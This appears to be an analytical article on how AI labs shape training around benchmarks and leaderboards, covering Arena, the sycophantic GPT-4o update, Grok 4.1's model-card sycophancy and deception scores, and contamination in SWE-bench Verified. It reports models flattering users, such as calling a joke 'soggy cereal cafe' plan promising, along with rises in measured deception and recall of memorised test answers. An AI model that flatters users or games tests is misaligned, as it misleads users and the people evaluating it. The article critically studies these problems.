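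Musk still advertises first-place rankings. In August 2026 he announced that Grok 4.6 had scored highest on CursorBench, another coding test. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 tops CursorBench at $2.81 per task, far below rivals* (2026), Grok led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by 70.8% to 70.5%, at about a sixth of the cost per task. For most buyers the price would matter far more than 0.3 points. Musk's own sentence was about the rank, and the costs appeared in someone else's post, which he quoted.

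### Training on the test and training for the task

People who accuse a lab of "training for the benchmark" often conflate two practices with different effects. A lab trains on the test when its training data includes the test's own questions or answers, which lets the model score well by recall. Training for the task means using other problems that require the same skill. A learner driver does this by practising parallel parking because the examiner will ask for it, and learns to park as a result.

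Much of machine learning has always worked in the second way. The ImageNet contest provided a large set of labelled pictures for training and a separate set for testing, and the organisers expected contestants to train for the task. In 2012 an eight-layer neural network trained this way easily beat the other entries. Quanta Magazine credits it with starting the deep learning revolution, and being built for the contest hasn't hurt its reputation.

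Training for the task can still go wrong if the practice problems are too narrow. The example below uses invented figures. A model starts out solving 60% of problems of every type, and its developer tries three kinds of extra training to raise its score on a public test of 100 coding problems.

| Extra training | Public test | New problems of the same kind | Everyday coding work |
|---|---|---|---|
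| None | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 20 of the test's own problems, with answers | 68% | 60% | 60% |
| 50,000 close imitations of the test's problems | 80% | 80% | 61% |
| A wide range of tasks that need the same skills | 75% | 75% | 70% |

In the second row, the model could already solve 12 of the 20 leaked problems, so memorising them all adds 8 points, and nothing else improves. An outsider can detect this by writing new problems of the same kind and checking whether the model's score drops. This check wouldn't detect the narrow drilling in the third row, because the model has learned to solve such problems. Only the last column separates drilling from broad practice, and it is the hardest of the three to measure. A developer who looked only at the public test would choose drilling over broad practice and ship the model that is worse at everyday work.

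The drilled model's improvement from 60% to 80% is worth paying for if customers often need help with exactly the kind of problem in the test. Narrow training misleads people mainly when they read the score as a sign of wider ability, as buyers of a general coding assistant are likely to do.

The xAI project, as AI CERTs describes it, trained Grok to build web pages from short descriptions, a skill many people want in a model. WebDev Arena, like the rest of Arena, has no fixed questions to memorise. The bigger concern is how the contractors decided which page was better, since a page can look good and have buttons that do nothing. Practice on WebDev-style prompts would be ordinary skill-building if contractors judged pages by whether they worked, but it would teach Grok to favour appearance over function when the two conflict if they judged by what a hurried voter would pick.

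### Sutskever on how labs choose training tasks

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, described in general terms how tests come to influence training in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He was trying to explain why models did so well on hard tests while their economic effect lagged far behind. His example was a coding assistant that introduced a second bug while fixing the first, then brought back the first while fixing the second.

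Sutskever offered two explanations. One, which he called more whimsical, was that reinforcement learning makes models too single-minded. The other concerned the choice of training data. Developers hardly had to choose data for pretraining, because they used everything, but for reinforcement learning they have to decide which tasks to include from an enormous variety. He said he had heard that every company has teams that produce new training environments and add them to the mix.

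These teams need ideas, and Sutskever said that "people take inspiration from the evals" (evaluations). A researcher wants the model to do well at launch and asks what training would help with the tests that everyone will look at. Sutskever thought that labs do this inadvertently. On this account, no one has to cheat or even care much about rankings, because public tests are a convenient list of things a good model should be able to do.

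Sutskever's explanation also depends on models generalising poorly, meaning that they carry little of what they learn in one kind of task over to another. If practising contest problems also made a model better at maintaining a company's software, it wouldn't matter much where the idea for the practice came from. He compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best with another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed with him that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever said that current models resemble the first student, only more so, because developers collect every contest problem they can find and then generate variations.

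Patel joked that the real reward hacking was being done by human researchers who focus too much on evals. Reward hacking is when a model earns reward without doing what its developers wanted. He saw two ways labs could respond. They could add many more kinds of training environment, so that contest problems make up a smaller share of the training, or they could look for a training method that lets a model learn from one environment and improve in others. The choice of tests would matter more under the first approach, because labs would draw on the tests when deciding what to add, and less under the second.

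Sutskever knows how a frontier lab works, but he had left OpenAI in 2024, and he said part of his account was hearsay. He also had a stake in the argument. His new company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), and in the same interview he argued that the field needs new research more than larger versions of the current recipe. Poor generalisation is the best reason to believe him about that. His remark about where teams get their ideas serves his company's interest less directly, and it is modest enough to be credible, since researchers who want their model to look good at launch probably do look at the tests.

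Nathan Lambert, a developer with more recent experience and one of the researchers behind Olmo 3, writes, "Hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard." In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (2026), he adds that raising scores is expensive, but that developers have a much clearer idea of how to do it than of how to design meaningful tests at the frontier. If he is right, labs find it hard to choose a target, and a public test that gains attention gives them one they already know how to pursue.

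### Chen on pressure from buyers and managers

Edwin Chen, the founder of Surge AI, said on Lenny's Podcast in December 2025 that some companies train for academic benchmarks they don't believe in. According to Chen, their marketing teams need to show progress on the tests that every other company quotes, even if ignoring those tests would make the model better at real tasks. Surge sells human-written training data, training environments and evaluations, and Unsupervised Learning's *CEO of Surge AI Edwin Chen on Why Frontier Labs Are Diverging* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google among Surge's clients.

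Chen said the pressure to rank well on Arena starts with buyers. A business customer asks a lab's sales team why it should buy a model that ranks only fifth. The company then has to pay attention to the ranking, and it passes the pressure on to the people who train the model. Chen said researchers tell Surge that "the only way I'm going to get promoted" is to climb the leaderboard, even though they expect this to make the model less accurate and worse at following instructions.

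In Chen's account, labs do follow their customers, but those customers choose models by their leaderboard rank. A buyer who can't test ten models relies on the ranking, and so passes the preferences of Arena's voters on to the labs without sharing them. The buyer may then dislike the answers that the ranking encouraged.

Chen also said that formatting, emojis and sheer length are the easiest way to climb, even if the model starts to make things up. Surge AI makes the same case in an attack on LMArena on its own site, where it reports that it checked 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, voters preferred an answer which claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. (The rectangular pan has nearly twice the area.)

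The cake pan is a clear mistake, but the 52% disagreement rate is hard to interpret. If there were only two possible votes, random votes would disagree with Surge's judges about half the time. Taken at face value, the figure means that the votes carried no information about quality as Surge sees it. That could happen in a sample of close contests, where both answers are about equally good. It is much less plausible for Arena as a whole, because votes unrelated to quality could hardly place stronger models above weaker ones as often as Arena does. The figure depends heavily on which votes Surge chose and how its judges treated answers of similar quality.

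Surge has an obvious reason to criticize both Arena and automatic tests, because it sells the alternative Chen prefers, in which experts hold long conversations with a model and check its answers carefully. Lenny's Newsletter's *The 100-person AI lab that became Anthropic and Google's secret weapon* says the company took in more than $1 billion in the year before with fewer than 100 employees, so a shift towards expert evaluation would be worth a lot to it. The remark about promotions is also second-hand. Chen named no researcher or lab, and what he presented as a quotation may combine several conversations.

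On the other hand, Chen, as a supplier, talks to more post-training teams than most outsiders do, and his story does not flatter his customers. It also fits LMArena's statement that its own customers pay for evaluations to improve their models. The claim that some researchers feel pressure to climb Arena is therefore fairly believable. Chen's evidence that this pressure has made particular models worse is much weaker. He said on Unsupervised Learning that one frontier lab's models had regressed for 6 to 12 months without anyone knowing, but he did not name the lab, so no one can check the claim.

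Sutskever and Chen agree that tests influence what labs train on, but disagree about whether the people involved know that it does harm. This disagreement matters for any remedy. Keeping some tests hidden until the end of development, as the Olmo 3 team did, could help a team that drifts towards the tests by accident to correct itself, but a team whose promotions depend on a public rank would have little reason to look at the hidden results.

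Chen said labs sometimes use simpler methods too, such as changing a model's standing instructions for a test or the number of times they run it. Grok 4's scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from nearly 1,000 experts, give an idea of how much such choices can matter. Scientific American reported that it scored 25.4% on its own, 38.6% with tools such as web search, and 44.4% in a version that runs several AI agents together. xAI gave the figures separately, so readers could compare scores obtained under similar conditions.

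### Denials and precautions

Labs that deny gaming benchmarks usually deny training on the test, as Meta did over Llama 4. Such a denial can be true of a lab that has bought thousands of practice problems modelled on the same test, because it doesn't rule out training for the task. The denial is not always evasive, since critics usually make the more serious charge of training on the test.

A lab that wants to keep test questions out of its training data generally searches the data for long runs of words that also occur in the test, and deletes the matches. This works well for exact copies but less reliably for translations and rewordings. It doesn't remove new problems in the same style, which the lab may want to keep anyway. The Olmo 3 team filtered its data this way and still found a whole maths test in it.

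A lab's good intentions therefore don't reliably keep test answers out of its training data. According to *BYOB*, OpenAI reported in early 2026 that its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce from memory published fixes from SWE-bench Verified, a prominent coding test. This doesn't show that any of the three companies trained on the fixes deliberately, because the test's problems come from public software projects and any crawler could have collected the fixes from the open web. OpenAI's report deserves more weight than most statements of this kind because it counted against OpenAI's own model as well as its rivals'. The company also declared the test no longer suitable and recommended a harder one.

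Some labs may also resist the pressure to train for rankings. Chen said that certain companies ignore marketing and work only on how their models handle real tasks. When Rachitsky asked which, he named Anthropic, calling it "very principled" about what it does and doesn't care about. Anthropic is a Surge customer, so Chen risked little by praising it. He did not say that Anthropic ignores leaderboards altogether, and a company can follow some tests while ignoring others.

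A better defence of following public tests is that the alternatives also have faults. Somebody has to decide what a model should practise, and Chen himself calls post-training partly an art, in which the taste of the people in charge affects everything from how a web page looks to what counts as a good poem. A public test at least lets outsiders see and criticise the target. A lab that trained only for its private idea of quality could drift just as far from what users need, and outsiders would take longer to notice.

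A lab's decision not to publish a score is harder to interpret. It removes one reason to train for the test, since the score won't appear in the launch post. But the lab can still use the test internally, and it may be withholding the score because its model did badly rather than because it objects to the test on principle. The refusal is most convincing when the lab gives up a favorable result, for example by dropping a test on which its model leads.

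Outsiders can check very few of these claims because the frontier labs keep their data and training environments secret, partly because rivals would copy them. xAI's aim on WebDev Arena became public only because a journalist obtained the contractors' documents. The Allen Institute for AI, by contrast, publishes Olmo 3's training data, so anyone can search it for test questions or count the examples that imitate a particular benchmark.

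## GPT-4o and Grok 4.1: training on what users prefer

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because it made the model flatter users. When xAI announced in November that its new Grok 4.1 ranked first on Arena, it also published test results in which the model was more sycophantic than Grok 4. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, for example by exploiting the quirks of the people who rate a model's answers instead of improving them.

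A lab could train a model on what users prefer to climb a vote-based ranking, or to get more people to use its chatbot, even if it never looks at rankings. The record on GPT-4o is detailed enough to compare these two motives, but there is much less evidence for Grok 4.1.

### The GPT-4o update

For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that engineers made many versions of GPT-4o for the April update and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. OpenAI then A/B tested these on some of its users. Users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

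The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and recent data. OpenAI later explained that one of them was an extra reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A new reward can do this even if the old one stays the same, because training responds to the total. Suppose, as an invented example, that a user describes a poor business idea. The main signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering answer 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.3 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal makes up a tenth of the total, the frank answer scores 0.75 and the flattering one 0.63. At a quarter the two answers tie, and above that training favours flattery. Two changes that each raised the thumbs signal's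 share by 15 percentage points would look harmless in separate tests, but together they would make training favour flattery.

OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected to HH, which it found too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user. Other testers were more worried about style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against good test scores and a successful trial with users, and chose to release HH, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

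OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April, and complaints began almost at once. One user tested the chatbot with a joke business, a "soggy cereal cafe", and it answered that the plan had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that version, released in late March and known as GG, was sycophantic too. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot "too sycophant-y and annoying". The company kept GG because going back further would have meant losing gains in maths, science and coding. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in this period, three of whom died. How far the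 chatbot caused the crises remains uncertain.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The diagnosis makes sense for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People usually rate an answer before they have tried its advice, so a pleasant answer can beat a useful one. But HH had also done better on daily return visits, which measure something longer-lasting than a reaction to one answer. People may keep coming back to a chatbot because it flatters them, so a longer horizon would not necessarily have exposed the problem.

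### Arena's part in OpenAI's decisions

OpenAI's two explanations and the Times investigation don't mention Arena. The connection comes from a Wall Street Journal article, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), in which people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI "paid close attention to LM Arena". Low (2025) reposted the article on a business blog in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*.

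They also described a source of training data besides the thumbs ratings. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed users two answers and asked which they preferred. OpenAI turned these choices into a training signal, which it called LUPO internally, short for "local user preference optimization".

Early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on user signals showed little improvement on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning. But one did far better than expected when OpenAI put it on Arena anonymously before release. GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default in May 2024 and topped Arena with record scores. Its success with users led engineers to keep relying on the same signals in later updates, although some staff warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

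This is better evidence for the reward route than anything in the Llama 4 case, because it concerns how OpenAI trained a model that it released to everyone. On this account, an Arena result helped justify a training signal that OpenAI's own ability tests had given it little reason to favour. However, the witnesses are anonymous, and "success with users" covers more than Arena. OpenAI also tracked GPT-4o's effect on the number of daily users, using dashboards that staff could see. One person who worked on the model called the increase in use "a 'wow' bump", and managers praised the results at company meetings.

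OpenAI hardly needed Arena's votes as training data. ChatGPT showed its users as many comparisons in about a day as the Cohere-led study of Arena examined in total. But OpenAI could use Arena to see how its model did against Google's and Anthropic's, which it couldn't learn from ChatGPT's comparisons because both answers were its own. The two kinds of comparison are otherwise so similar that a model that learns to win one should do well in the other. One of the Journal's sources said a lab can "max out the score" by training a model to match users' preferences in side-by-side tests.

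In an early December 2025 memo, Altman linked training on user signals to leaderboard rank. Google's Gemini 3 had overtaken OpenAI on Arena the month before, and he declared a "code red". He told staff that the first priority was to improve the models through "better use of user signals" and that, for example, "we should be at the top of things like LM arena".

In the memo, OpenAI's chief executive treats a public rank as a goal for post-training. Tangermann goes further than the memo in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, reading it as a decision to raise engagement even if the models become more sycophantic. According to the Journal, Altman thought OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of these signals, and the company says it had adjusted its training to keep the signals from becoming too powerful.

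He wrote it seven months after the rollback, so it can't explain the April update. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released the following week, may not have resulted from it either. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, told reporters that the model was not a direct result of the code red (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*).

### Grok 4.1's rank and its model card

On 17 November 2025 xAI announced that the thinking version of Grok 4.1, which reasons before it answers, was first on Arena's text leaderboard with 1483 points. It was 31 points ahead of the best model from any other company, which by Arena's formula means winning about 54% of votes between the two. The lead lasted a few hours, according to VentureBeat's *Musk's xAI launches Grok 4.1 with lower hallucination rate on the web*, because Google then released Gemini 3, which scored 1501.

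xAI had also compared preliminary versions with the previous Grok on its own live traffic, from 1 to 14 November. Grok 4.1 won these blind comparisons 64.78% of the time. If there were no ties, that would equal a lead of about 106 points on Arena's scale. The Arena entry had a codename, quasarflux, which suggests that xAI tested the model there anonymously as well. Before launch the company therefore probably had votes from two sources, and both would have favoured the new model.

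The less flattering results are in xAI's safety document, *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025). It includes MASK, a test of 1,000 questions that checks whether a model states its beliefs faithfully under pressure to lie, and a separate measure of sycophancy. Lower scores are better on both. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* and Gizmodo's *They Updated Grok. It's Very Eager to Please* compare the results with Grok 4's.

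| Model | Deception (MASK) | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| Grok 4.1, thinking | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Grok 4.1, non-thinking | 0.46 | 0.23 |

Sycophancy rose to roughly three times its earlier level, but the increase in deception is much less certain. If xAI asked each model all 1,000 questions once, and the errors were independent, the difference between two scores would have a standard error of about 0.022. The thinking version's rise of 0.06 would then probably be real, while the other version's rise of 0.03 could easily be noise. xAI wrote that training a model to be honest reduces deception and that it had trained Grok 4.1 this way. If deception rose anyway, some other part of the training probably increased it.

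The most likely cause is xAI's work on Grok's personality. According to xAI's account, repeated by the AI model catalogue LLM Stats, the company used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve style, personality, helpfulness and alignment, with other reasoning models as the reward models. The two versions of Grok 4.1 also took the top places on EQ-Bench3, a test of emotional intelligence, and xAI showcased a sympathetic reply to someone who missed their cat. A warmer manner might please Arena's voters and also make a model more likely to agree with people who are wrong. If so, a single change would have raised both numbers.

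The published figures don't show how many votes, if any, Grok 4.1 won through sycophancy. Its non-thinking version was more sycophantic than its thinking version but ranked lower, and Grok 4 had come third on Arena that summer with a sycophancy score of only 0.07. Neither comparison isolates the effect of sycophancy, because reasoning improves answers in other ways and Grok 4 faced older rivals. Grok 4.1 also made fewer factual errors than its predecessors, according to xAI, and voters may have rewarded it for that. The way xAI trained the model's personality probably contributed to both its rank and its sycophancy.

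### Ranking, growth or preference training

Three explanations for the flattery are in circulation, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard pressure | A lab adopts changes that win public votes, even if they do little for its own product | Altman made a top Arena rank a goal in December 2025, but no reported decision put rank ahead of usage |
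| Growth in users | A lab keeps the versions people return to and reverses changes that drive them away | OpenAI chose HH after a trial in which people returned more often, and brought GPT-4o back after complaints |
| Preference training | A model becomes flattering when quick approval weighs heavily in its reward, whatever the lab's motive | OpenAI traced much of the April flattery to the weight it gave user feedback |

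Preference training explains how flattery gets into a model, while ranking and growth are reasons for a lab to train on preferences, so the three explanations are compatible. The motive is hard to identify from the model's behaviour because a lab that trains on its own users' choices will tend to rise on Arena even if nobody at the lab cares about Arena.

OpenAI made a decision in August 2025 that helps distinguish the pursuit of leaderboard rank from the pursuit of user growth. It had released GPT-5, which it described as "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o and less likely to use emojis. Many users found the new model cold, and Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Bringing back a model more than a year old helps a company keep subscribers without improving its leaderboard rank.

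Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, raised the same concern in an October message to all employees. He declared a "Code Orange" and said the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Usage had not always mattered so much at OpenAI. Turley recalled that when his team began to track it in early 2023, some colleagues asked why it would matter whether people used the chatbot.

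OpenAI still measured ChatGPT by its growth after the code red. In February 2026, Altman told staff that ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10% a month, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is growing again, plans new model this week*. OpenAI had reason to watch growth because it had missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

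The growth explanation also has a problem, because OpenAI withdrew HH even though its trial users had come back more often. OpenAI probably changed its mind because of public ridicule. The A/B test measured a small group's behavior over a short time, and it couldn't measure the damage to the company's reputation once hundreds of millions of people had the model.

On balance, OpenAI's usage figures explain the April update better than Arena does. The company would very probably have trained on user preferences even without Arena, since it had the data and its business depended on pleasing people. Arena seems to have mattered less. In 2024 it gave engineers outside confirmation that their user signals worked, and in late 2025 it gave Altman a way to show staff that Google had moved ahead. No comparable account of the internal decisions behind Grok 4.1 has come out, so the motive is unknown.

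A high leaderboard rank didn't guarantee the growth OpenAI wanted, either. 爱范儿's *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TIME cover story, reports that OpenAI's models led leaderboards but weren't good enough products, and that ChatGPT's rapid growth had distracted the company from coding and business customers. Anthropic won many of those customers.

### Less flattering models and their ranks

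If voters reward flattery, a lab that removes it should lose places, and GPT-5 offers a partial test of this. OpenAI had made GPT-5 less agreeable, but *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* still puts GPT-5 Chat first in the preliminary results of a vote ranking that Scale AI started in September 2025, with Claude Opus 4.1 second. In this ranking, people occasionally compare the answer from the model they are using with one from a randomly chosen model.

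Scale adjusts its scores for length, formatting and loading time, which makes the result less reassuring than it looks. Its analysis found that users strongly prefer certain styles, so a plainer model might do worse in a raw vote count. The adjustments also don't isolate agreeableness, so the scores can't show whether GPT-5 lost votes by flattering people less.

GPT-5's mixed reception also suggests that votes and usage measure different things. The model ranked first when people compared single answers, but a vocal group of ChatGPT users felt they had lost a friend. That kind of attachment grows over many conversations, so it affects how often people return but hardly shows up in votes on single answers. A company may therefore have a stronger incentive to build an ingratiating chatbot if it trains for growth than if it only wants to rank high.

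xAI addressed the problem more directly in 2026. Its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes a penalty for harmful tendencies, which it says include sycophancy and deception. During reinforcement learning, another language model rates the severity of any undesirable behaviour in a response, and xAI lowers the reward accordingly. It applies the penalty in training environments built to provoke the behaviour, or across several ordinary ones. In effect, xAI added a separate penalty for flattery to the reward, whereas OpenAI's April update had given more weight to approval. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* shows that the company, now called SpaceXAI, was still testing for sycophancy when it released that model in August.

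The penalty's effect on Grok's rank is unknown. A fair test would compare Arena votes for two versions of Grok 4.20, one trained with the penalty and one without. xAI could run this test privately under Arena's rules, but no such comparison appears to be public.

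## SWE-bench, a coding test that became a target

SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real software bugs, was the standard measure of AI coding ability from 2024 until early 2026. It grades code by running tests, so a model can't raise its score by being agreeable, as a chatbot can when people vote on its answers. During those years, developers also copied the benchmark's format to build training environments. Many published their methods and results, so outsiders can see how this kind of training affects a model.

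### From bug report to score

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They collected about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, and kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved a reported issue, and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

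One of them, which appears in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. It works like this:

1. The model receives the text of the issue. Here, a user reports that Django accepts usernames that end in a line break.
2. The model also receives the repository, meaning all of the project's code, as it stood before the fix. The average repository in SWE-bench has 438,000 lines, so finding the right ones is much of the work.
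3. The model edits the code and submits its changes. The human programmer had fixed this bug by changing the symbol for "end of text" in two lines.
4. The harness runs two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen. One set failed before the human fix and passed after it. The other passed both times, and it shows whether the model has broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

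Jimenez and colleagues reported in October 2023 that the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. In the table, "Verified" is a cleaned-up set of 500 tasks that OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators released in August 2024.

| Date | System | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Claude 2 | SWE-bench | 1.96% |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | SWE-bench | 16% |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | Verified | 33.2% |
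| July 2025 | mini-SWE-agent | Verified | 65% |
| Six months before the audit | Best reported | Verified | 74.9% |
| February 2026 | Best reported | Verified | 80.9% |

Much of the early part of this rise came from changes in the harness and the test. Claude 2 couldn't explore the repository. A search program chose files for it and, with a typical setting, found none of the right ones in almost half of the tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4's score on an easier set of 300 tasks ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the harness.

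GPT-4o's two scores come from the same month, and the score doubled because the test had changed. To make Verified, 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks and rejected 68.3% of them, mostly for vague instructions or unfair tests.

Later gains came more from the models. Mini-SWE-agent, a harness of only 100 lines of Python, scored 65% in July 2025, according to SWE-bench's website. A harness that simple adds little skill, so most of the ability must have been in the model it ran.

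### How the format moved into training

Jimenez and colleagues released SWE-bench with 19,000 training examples from 37 projects outside the benchmark. These examples had no runnable tests, so researchers could train a model to imitate the human fixes but couldn't run tests to check whether the model's own fixes worked.

In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) filled that gap. They used SWE-bench's scripts to extract and check tasks from 11 new projects, and spent about 200 hours getting the software to run. The resulting dataset, SWE-Gym, had 2,438 tasks. They had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempt some of the tasks, kept 491 successful attempts, and fine-tuned an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, to imitate them. The model's score on Verified rose from 7.0% to 20.6%.

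In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) made the process much cheaper by reversing it. They took working projects, introduced bugs until some tests failed, and had a language model write the bug reports. For $1,360 they made 50,000 tasks from 128 projects. The same Qwen model, fine-tuned on 5,016 successful attempts by Claude, reached 40.2% on Verified. Four of the researchers had also created SWE-bench, and the benchmark's website invites visitors to use SWE-smith to train their own models.

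These developers trained their models for the kind of task in SWE-bench but left its 12 projects out of the training data. *R2E-Gym* (2025) did the same, using tasks from 10 other projects.

SWE-bench's grading rule has also become a training reward. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented model, describes training environments in which the model gets up to 200 turns to fix an issue in a GitHub project. The project's tests then run to check whether the right ones have changed from failing to passing, as in SWE-bench's grading.

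SWE-bench has therefore influenced open models through both their training tasks and their reward. Frontier labs don't publish their training environments, so there is no equivalent proof for them. But Sutskever's account of teams taking inspiration from public tests is consistent with a similar influence, and a lab that wanted better coding scores would have had little reason to ignore a method that cost $1,360 to set up.

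### What the practice taught

Training a model to fix bugs may or may not make it better at other programming work. In *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments*, Zhu, Gandhi and Neubig (2025) took models trained on the SWE-bench format and tested them on two other tasks. SWT-Bench tests whether a model can write a test that exposes a reported bug, and Commit-0 tests whether it can build a software library from an outline. In *Hybrid-Gym*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

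| Training | Fixing bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | Writing tests (SWT-Bench Verified) | Building libraries (Commit-0 Lite) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 7.0% | 9.0% | 8.3% |
| SWE-Gym | 20.6% | 2.8% | 9.6% |
| R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 4.4% | 11.6% |
| SWE-smith | 40.2% | 10.6% | 12.4% |
| Hybrid-Gym | 32.4% | 16.9% | 13.5% |

R2E-Gym raised the model's bug-fixing score almost fivefold but halved its test-writing score. A developer who looked only at SWE-bench would have missed the loss. The loss matters to users because, in research that Xie and colleagues cite, more than 70% of real requests to coding agents were for something other than fixing issues.

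SWE-smith did better, with gains on all three tests, though the gain on SWE-bench was by far the largest. The variety of its projects may explain this. Yang and colleagues found that scores on Verified rose as they trained on more projects, even with the same number of examples, and Xie and colleagues found the same with their own tasks.

Hybrid-Gym, Xie and colleagues' own training set, contains no bug fixing. In one exercise, the model gets a description of a function, has to find it among thousands of others, and leaves a comment there. Training on Hybrid-Gym still raised the score on Verified to 32.4%, well above SWE-Gym's result. Part of the gain came from learning to work as an agent. The untrained model got stuck repeating the same action in about 29% of its attempts, and the trained one in under 2%. A higher SWE-bench score can therefore reflect useful general habits, though training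 on SWE-bench's format is not always the best way to teach them.

Zhu et al. and Xie et al. were both promoting their own training sets, which gave them a reason to stress the weaknesses of older ones. But Graham Neubig worked on both papers and had also worked on SWE-Gym, the set that comes out worst, so rivalry alone doesn't explain the criticism.

A bigger reason for caution is that the models in the table learned by copying a stronger model's answers, while frontier labs rely heavily on reinforcement learning. *SWE-RL* (2025) suggests that this difference matters. It applied reinforcement learning to records of past software changes, rewarding a model for fixes that resembled the human ones. The model improved on five other kinds of task, including mathematics and general language understanding, whereas a version that learned from examples got worse on average. The decline in test writing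 after training on SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym may therefore be less common in frontier models.

### OpenAI's audit of Verified

By February 2026 the best scores on Verified had almost stopped rising, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test were the cause. It selected 138 tasks that o3, one of its reasoning models, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks.

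Most of the flawed tests were too strict. One requires a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears in the human fix but not in the bug report, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. Others check for features that the bug report doesn't mention.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 tended to fail. It comes to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. If those 82 were impossible and the other tasks were sound, a perfect programmer who had never seen the human fixes would score about 84%, and the best models were already at 81%.

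Some models passed tasks they should have failed. GPT-5.2, for example, solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option named "edit_only", which the bug report didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it had memorized this option from a later version of Django.

In a wider search for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, and found that they could recite fixes from memory. Gemini 3 Flash needed only the ID of the username task to reproduce the fix, with the correct line numbers. OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks each model could recall, so the audit proves that contamination happened but doesn't show how much it raised scores. OpenAI had already warned when it launched Verified that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks.

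OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and asked other labs to do the same. Steel.dev's *SWE-bench Verified*, a third-party tracker, lists GPT-5.2 at 80.0%, slightly behind the best score at the time, so OpenAI had little to lose. The tracker also lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 80.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 79.6%. One percentage point on Verified is five tasks, so the flawed tasks could easily decide the order of the leading models.

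### The replacement and its flaws

OpenAI recommended replacing it with SWE-bench Pro, a harder test that Scale AI had released in September 2025 with longer and more varied tasks. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) reports that the same four frontier models led on both Verified and Pro but scored considerably lower on Pro. As with ImageNet, the ranking changed less than the scores.

OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI had AI agents and human engineers review the tasks that an automatic filter had flagged. The agent-led review found 200 broken tasks, and the engineers found 249. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

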